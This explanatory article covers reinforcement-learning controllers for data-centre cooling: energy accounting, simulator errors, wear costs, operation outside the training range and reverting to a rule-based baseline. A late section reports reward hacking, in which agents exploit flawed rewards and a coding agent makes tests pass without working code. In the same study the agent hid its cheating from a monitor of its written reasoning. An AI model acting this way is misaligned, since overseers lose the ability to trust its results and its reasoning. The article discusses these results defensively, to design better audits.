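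The table applies this to some of the claims. The Google row assumes a PUE of 1.09, the fleet's 2025 average, although the site tested in 2016 may have had a higher one. The Meta row assumes a site PUE of 1.1 and supply fans that use 5 per cent as much power as the servers, about the same share as the air units in Zhan and colleagues' rooms.

| Claimed saving | Saving as a share of the total | Rise in IT power that would erase it |
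|---|---|---|
| 10% of cooling at the example site | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Google: 15% of PUE overhead | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Meta: 20% of supply-fan energy | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, room A: 21% of air-unit energy | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, room B: 20% of air-unit energy | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The total for Zhan and colleagues' rooms includes only the servers and the air units, so the share of the whole site's energy would be smaller. Savings of 20 per cent and 40 per cent therefore both come to about 1 per cent of total energy. That is still worth having at a large site, since 1 per cent of 100 megawatts is 1 megawatt.

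It is also small enough for a rise in server power to cancel. In the Green Grid's worst case for older air-cooled servers, power rose by about 1.3 per cent per degree, so inlet air one degree warmer could erase most of these savings. At the 0.28 per cent per degree that Zhang and colleagues measured on a liquid-cooled server, coolant would have to be about four or five degrees warmer to do the same. An operator who already has a result for cooling energy can use the last column to decide whether to run the longer trial of total energy. If the reference servers or a step test can rule out a rise in IT power of that size, the site probably saved energy. If they can't, the operator needs the longer trial.

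## What complete accounting cannot guarantee about a learned policy

An operator can count every energy flow, minimise total site energy for a fixed amount of work, and still end up with a bad policy. The simulator used for training may be wrong, and some harms occur years later or at a power station. The plant may also operate under conditions absent from the training data, or the score may contain measurement errors that training rewards the policy for exploiting.

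### An agent that always chose the coldest setting

*2ZoneDataCenterHVAC_wEconomizer Power optimization always at lower setpoint* (2023), a question on a forum for building-energy modellers, describes an agent trained in the EnergyPlus simulator. The agent's score apparently included IT power, and it always picked the lowest cooling setpoint because colder air cut the simulated IT power by much more than it raised cooling power. The user asked whether the model was at fault. The post gives no figures, so it is only an anecdote.

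The user had connected EnergyPlus to the learning program with a package called Sinergym. Sinergym's documentation lists the same example building for its data-centre tasks, so a fault in that building's servers could affect other people's agents too. *Sinergym* (2024), the paper that presents the package, points out that studies often define their set-ups only partly, so it is hard to trace such a fault through published results.

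Big Ladder Software's *Zone Internal Gains*, a copy of the EnergyPlus documentation, explains how the simulator models an air-cooled server. One curve gives the power of everything except the fans, as a function of computing load and inlet temperature. A second gives the airflow, and a third converts airflow into fan power. The modeller supplies all three curves, so the simulated servers' response to temperature is only as realistic as the curves are. EnergyPlus also has a simpler equipment model, described in Big Ladder Software's *Group*, which multiplies a design power by a schedule and ignores temperature, so it would make warm settings look better than they are.

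An engineer can check the curves by fixing the computing load, raising the simulated inlet temperature in steps from 15 to 35 °C, and comparing the simulated server power with measurements. Dell's servers reached their minimum fan speed at about 24 °C, so a simulation is suspect if its fan power keeps falling steeply below that temperature.

Choosing the coldest setting isn't always a mistake. The table shows the effect of cooling the air by one degree in three invented buildings, each with 1,000 kW of IT power.

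| Building | Fall in IT power (kW) | Rise in cooling power (kW) | Change in total (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older servers in warm air, cooled by a chiller | 13 | 4 | −9 |
| Newer servers with fans at minimum speed, cooled by a chiller | 1 | 4 | +3 |
| The same newer servers, cooled by outside air | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the simulator for the second building used the first building's server curves, the agent would keep lowering the setpoint, and the real site would use 3 kW more for each degree.

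### Guarding against simulator errors

Simulator errors do more harm in a search than in an ordinary forecast. Suppose 20 settings all use the same power in reality, and the simulator's errors for them are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 kW. The controller picks the setting with the lowest predicted power, so the predicted saving averages about 9 kW, although the real saving is zero. With 512 settings, the false saving is about 15 kW. Similar settings usually share some of their error, which makes the effect smaller.

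In *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent overoptimistic predictions of this kind. They had 15 days of readings from a supercomputing centre in Singapore, where three room air units cooled 26 racks, but they could not test a controller there. Their neural network predicted the racks' average inlet temperature to within about 0.1 °C. However, most readings lay in the middle of the range and the network fitted those best, so it sometimes predicted temperatures that were too low. A controller relying on it could cut the airflow too far, and its predicted saving could be too large.

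During training, the program tests successive versions of the network on held-out data and keeps the best one. Li and colleagues changed this test to add up only the underestimates, max(actual − predicted, 0), instead of the squared errors. The table shows the effect with invented predictions for actual temperatures of 26.0, 26.4 and 26.8 °C.

| Version | Predictions (°C) | Sum of squared errors | Sum of underestimates (°C) |
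|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26.1, 26.4, 26.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| B | 26.3, 26.6, 26.9 | 0.14 | 0.0 |

The new test selects version B instead of the usual test's choice, version A, because B never underestimates, although it is less accurate. Even with this precaution, Li and colleagues estimated a saving of about 15 per cent of the air units' energy if the inlets could reach 26.6 °C, and about 10 per cent at 26.4 °C. Below 26.2 °C, the controller would have needed more cooling than the plant used. The estimated saving is therefore sensitive to errors of a tenth of a degree.

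The test guards against underestimating temperature, but not against underestimating server power. The network took rack power as an input, so it could not predict that the servers would draw more in warmer air. Whoever specifies the objective could apply the same rule to a model of server power and keep the version that underestimates it least. The rule works only on a model already trained in the ordinary way, because a network that always predicted 40 °C would also pass.

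Physical equations can rule out some impossible predictions. In a Stanford student project, *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient GPU Data-Center Cooling*, Chien (2026) trained controllers on logs from Marconi100, a 980-node supercomputer. A network that predicted PUE directly had a typical error of about 7.4, although the true ratio is near 1.5. Chien instead calculated chiller power as IT power multiplied by a learned ratio between 0.02 and 0.60, then calculated PUE from the predicted powers. This reduced the PUE error almost to zero, although Chien notes that it improved consistency, not overall accuracy.

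That constraint is loose, since at 1,000 kW of IT power it allows any chiller power from 20 to 600 kW. In simulation, the best controller cut cooling energy by 8.15 per cent and PUE from 1.259 to 1.238. A 1.7 per cent rise in IT power would cancel that saving, but the simulation could not produce such a rise because the model assumes that cooling can't affect IT power.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, DCVerse, that checks each action just before the plant carries it out. The paper cites surveys in which the share of data-centre operators who trust AI-based decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. DCVerse uses a digital twin, a simulation updated with live readings from the plant. Several trained policies propose actions, and the twin predicts the result of each. The system replaces any unsafe action with the nearest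 safe one and picks the best candidate. An engineer can then approve it, change it or fall back on a more cautious policy.

The twin predicted the cooling plant's power with an average error of 1.86 per cent. In tests inside the twin, a policy that controlled only the room air units saved 3.08 per cent of cooling energy, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09 per cent. The second policy made the water colder, which raised chiller power but lowered pump power by more. Pump power had the largest error, 2.89 per cent, of the six quantities that Zhang, Yan and colleagues checked, so the extra saving of one percentage point is uncertain.

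DCVerse trains and checks its policies in the same digital twin, so its checks can catch a badly trained policy but can miss an error in the twin. If the twin leaves out the response of the server fans, a policy that overheats the servers' air can pass every check.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues also discuss a mathematical guarantee for policies trained in a model. It comes from MOReL, a method that treats poorly understood situations as if they ended in a penalised shutdown. Leaving aside errors in the starting conditions, a policy's total score in the model can exceed its score on the plant by at most

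2γR_max α / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor, R_max is the largest reward or penalty in one step, and α is the model's largest error, over all situations and actions, in the probabilities of what happens next. With γ = 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and α = 0.01, the limit is 198. Total scores can only range from −100 to 100, so the guarantee allows almost any outcome. Better physics and fresh data can reduce α, but an average error such as 1.86 per cent does not reveal its value.

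The best remedy is to run the one-degree setpoint test on the real plant and compare the measured changes in IT and cooling power with the simulator's predictions. The test gives little information about settings far from those tried, so the controller's permitted range should widen in small steps as results come in.

### Costs that arrive later or somewhere else

Chien's best controller planned 50 seconds ahead, and each test lasted five minutes. It stayed within the temperature limits but slowed the fans and pumps. In a plant where racks take ten minutes to heat up, any overheating this caused might appear only after the test had ended. A longer simulation would reveal that overheating, but not wear, which can take years to appear.

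ASHRAE's estimates of equipment failures at 20 and 37.5 °C imply about 2.8 per cent more failures per degree, if each degree has the same proportional effect. Suppose a hall has 3,000 servers, 3 per cent of them, or 90, fail each year, and warming the hall by one degree saves 5 kW, worth $4,380 a year at $0.10 per kWh. The extra degree also causes about 2.5 more failures a year. If each failure costs more than about $1,750 in parts, labour and lost work, the warmer setting loses money.

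A live trial can't settle this, because the number of failures varies by nine or ten a year through chance alone. By the formula used earlier for trial length, the operator would need about 230 years at each temperature. An operator with 300,000 similar servers would still need more than two years. Most operators therefore have to estimate the cost of wear from manufacturers' data and check whether the preferred setpoint changes when they double or halve that estimate.

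Frequent switching also wears out machinery. If a compressor costs $60,000 to replace and lasts for 30,000 starts, each start costs $2, the same as 20 kWh of electricity at $0.10 per kWh. The objective can include this cost, or the specification can limit the number of starts per day.

Running a room warmer also reduces its cooling reserve. Suppose the inlets warm by 1 °C a minute when the chillers stop, and the servers have to shut down at 32 °C. A room at 22 °C has ten minutes before shutdown, and a room at 27 °C has five. If the chillers need eight minutes to restart after a power cut, only the cooler room keeps running. The training data may contain no such failure, and then nothing in the reward favours keeping a reserve.

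A hard limit protects against cooling failures better than a penalty in the objective does, because failures are rare and their cost is uncertain. The controller can estimate how long the hall would take to overheat at its present load if cooling failed, and reject any setting that leaves less than, say, ten minutes. The estimate needs a generous margin because it depends on the hall's heating rate, which few operators want to measure by turning off the cooling in a full hall.

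Generating electricity can also use water, in amounts that vary greatly between types of power station. If the power stations evaporate 2 litres per kWh, supplying a site that draws 1,300 kW uses 2,600 litres an hour, more than the 1,800 litres the site evaporated in the earlier cooling example. The controller's choice hardly affects the power stations' water use. Switching to evaporative cooling saved 60 kW in that example, which would save the power stations only 120 litres an hour while the site used 1,800 more. Off-site water can be worth reporting, but it would rarely change the best setting.

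### When conditions leave the training range

A policy can work well for the plant it trained on but fail after a heatwave, a change of servers or a new kind of workload. The IBM policy trained on San Francisco weather alone is one example. Chien's logs cover February, May and September 2022, so July temperatures may be outside their range.

The logs also show only a narrow range of actions. Marconi100's existing controller ran the pumps at nearly full speed, while Chien's best controller ran them at 51 to 67 per cent. To test the simulator, Chien replayed recorded actions and got a score of −7.94, close to the real score of −7.98. This is good evidence that the simulator is accurate for the recorded actions, but not for the lower pump speeds. The gap of 0.04 is also twice the improvement of the most cautious of the three controllers over the existing one. The best controller's improvement,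 0.68, is much larger than the gap, but it came from settings that the replay did not test.

The usual remedy is to train several models on the same data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Chien used five models and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever they disagreed. This helps when the models extrapolate differently, but fails when they all share a mistake, such as assuming that IT power doesn't depend on cooling.

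Range checks are simpler, but they must cover combinations of readings. A plant may have run in 35 °C weather and at full computing load, but never both at once. Separate checks on temperature and load would let the policy act when the two coincide, even though the chillers might not have enough capacity. A check on the distance to the nearest recorded conditions would detect the new combination, as long as the operator chose the readings and their scales sensibly.

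Hardware changes need a different check, because the plant's readings may look normal even though its response has changed. If new servers have smaller and faster fans, running at an inlet temperature of 27 °C may take several more kilowatts than before. The operator should repeat the one-degree test after each large refit. Retraining on recent logs alone isn't enough, since a policy that always holds the room at 26 °C produces no data about 24 °C. A few planned setpoint changes each month keep the data on other temperatures current.

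### When the score still mismeasures something

Even a score with the right terms depends on the measurements used to calculate it. Suppose only 50 of a hall's 200 racks have inlet sensors. A policy that directs cold air towards those racks can meet the temperature limit with less fan power while the others overheat. Similarly, if a sensor reads 2 °C low, the policy can keep that part of the room 2 °C too warm without a penalty.

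Counts of work can hide a slowdown. If the service limit is two seconds, a request that used to take 0.5 seconds and now takes 1.8 still counts as completed on time. Controllers that cap power have more ways to cause this than those that only adjust cooling, but the latter can also slow servers down by letting them get too hot.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings, and varied the agents' abilities, for example by using larger networks or longer training. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real aim. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed instead of short journeys, larger networks learned to hold a car on the slip road, which blocked the cars behind it and let traffic on the main road move faster.

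Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found similar behaviour in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. In training, a coding agent learned to make software tests pass without writing working code. When the researchers also strongly penalised signs of cheating in the agent's written reasoning, the agent still cheated but no longer wrote down its plans.

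Neither experiment involved a cooling plant, and the results only partly apply to one. A supervisory cooling controller chooses a few setpoints within fixed ranges and can't rewrite its own tests, so it has far fewer ways to exploit a flawed score. But the policy in the traffic experiment didn't need to understand the score to exploit it, because training favoured whatever raised the score. The same can happen with a badly placed temperature sensor. An operator who replaces a controller with a more powerful one should therefore repeat the tests, even if the reward hasn't changed.

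The coding result suggests keeping some measurements out of training. An operator could move portable sensors among the unmonitored racks, compare the site meter with a second meter, and record the response times themselves instead of only the share within the limit. If engineers keep adjusting the controller until it passes these checks, the checks are no longer independent, so some should stay unused until the final test.

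### A narrow reward with a full-system audit

Total site energy is the best default objective, but swings in computing load slow the controller's learning. Including prices for wear or carbon adds estimates that may be wrong, and training can produce a controller that exploits those errors too. An operator could instead train the controller to minimise cooling power, confine it to a range of temperatures where server power barely changes, and audit total energy separately.

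Simple algebra shows when this is safe. Let C(u) be overhead power and S(u) be server power at setting u, for the same computing. A controller that minimises C picks setting n, while the lowest total is at setting b. Since C(n) can't be higher than C(b), the narrow reward wastes at most

S(n) − S(b).

The waste therefore cannot exceed the change in server power across the permitted range. If the controller instead picks the setting w that minimises the total, using an estimate of S with error e(u), it wastes at most e(b) − e(w). The table is for an estimate that can be wrong by up to 5 kW in either direction.

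| Permitted inlet temperature | Change in server power (kW) | Most the narrow reward can waste (kW) | Most the wider reward can waste (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 °C | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 25–33 °C | 48 | 48 | 10 |

The narrow reward has the better worst case in the cooler range, but the server response is too large to leave out in the warmer range. These worst cases are upper limits, and the actual waste may be much smaller. A reward that uses the site meter directly needs no estimate of server power, but the controller will take longer to learn.

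| Question | A narrow reward with an audit is better if | A full-balance reward is better if |
|---|---|---|
| How much does server power change across the permitted range? | By less than the error in estimating it | By more than that error |
| What can the controller change? | Cooling settings only | Also power caps, batteries or job times |
| Who owns the servers? | Tenants whose work the landlord can't count | The operator of the building |
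| Is there a realistic simulator? | No, or its servers ignore temperature | Yes, and measurements confirm how its servers respond |

The narrow option depends on a separate program to enforce the temperature range and a reward that covers all the cooling equipment, so that the controller can't shift power from fans to chillers without a penalty. The audit should include a one-degree test and a check of reference servers every few months, plus a live trial of total energy before approval and after any large change. If a fault wasted 13 kW between two quarterly checks, the site would lose about 28,000 kWh, worth about $2,800. That may be less than the cost of a continuous audit at a small site, but a large group of sites would need more frequent checks.

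### When to return control to the baseline

Chien recommends safety interlocks that override the learned policy when temperature margins are tight. The baseline should be a tested set of rules and not another policy trained in the same simulator, which could share its errors. The plant should return to it if any of these signs appears:

- An inlet reaches the hard limit, or the estimated time to overheat falls below the minimum.
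- A sensor that the policy relies on freezes, jumps or drifts away from its neighbours.
- Weather, load or their combination lies outside the recorded range, or the models disagree more than they did in testing.
- Reference servers draw more power for the same work, by enough to cancel the cooling saving.
- Response times, unfinished jobs or reports of slowed processors rise without a matching rise in demand.
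- The gap between the site meter and the submeters changes whenever the controller changes a setting.
- The controller stays at the edge of its permitted range for days, or keeps reversing its own changes.
- The operator installs new servers, replaces cooling equipment or updates the firmware that controls the fans.

Signs of danger to the servers should trigger the switch automatically within seconds or minutes. Other signs can wait for an engineer, because a single odd reading may be harmless and frequent switching wastes energy. For instance, staying at the edge of the range may be correct in a cold week.

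Operators should practise the handover in hot weather and at high load, when it is hardest. A baseline tuned for a room at 22 °C may respond to one at 27 °C by starting every chiller at once. After a switch, the baseline should keep control until an engineer has found the cause. Otherwise, the learned policy could return to the same setting and trigger another switch.
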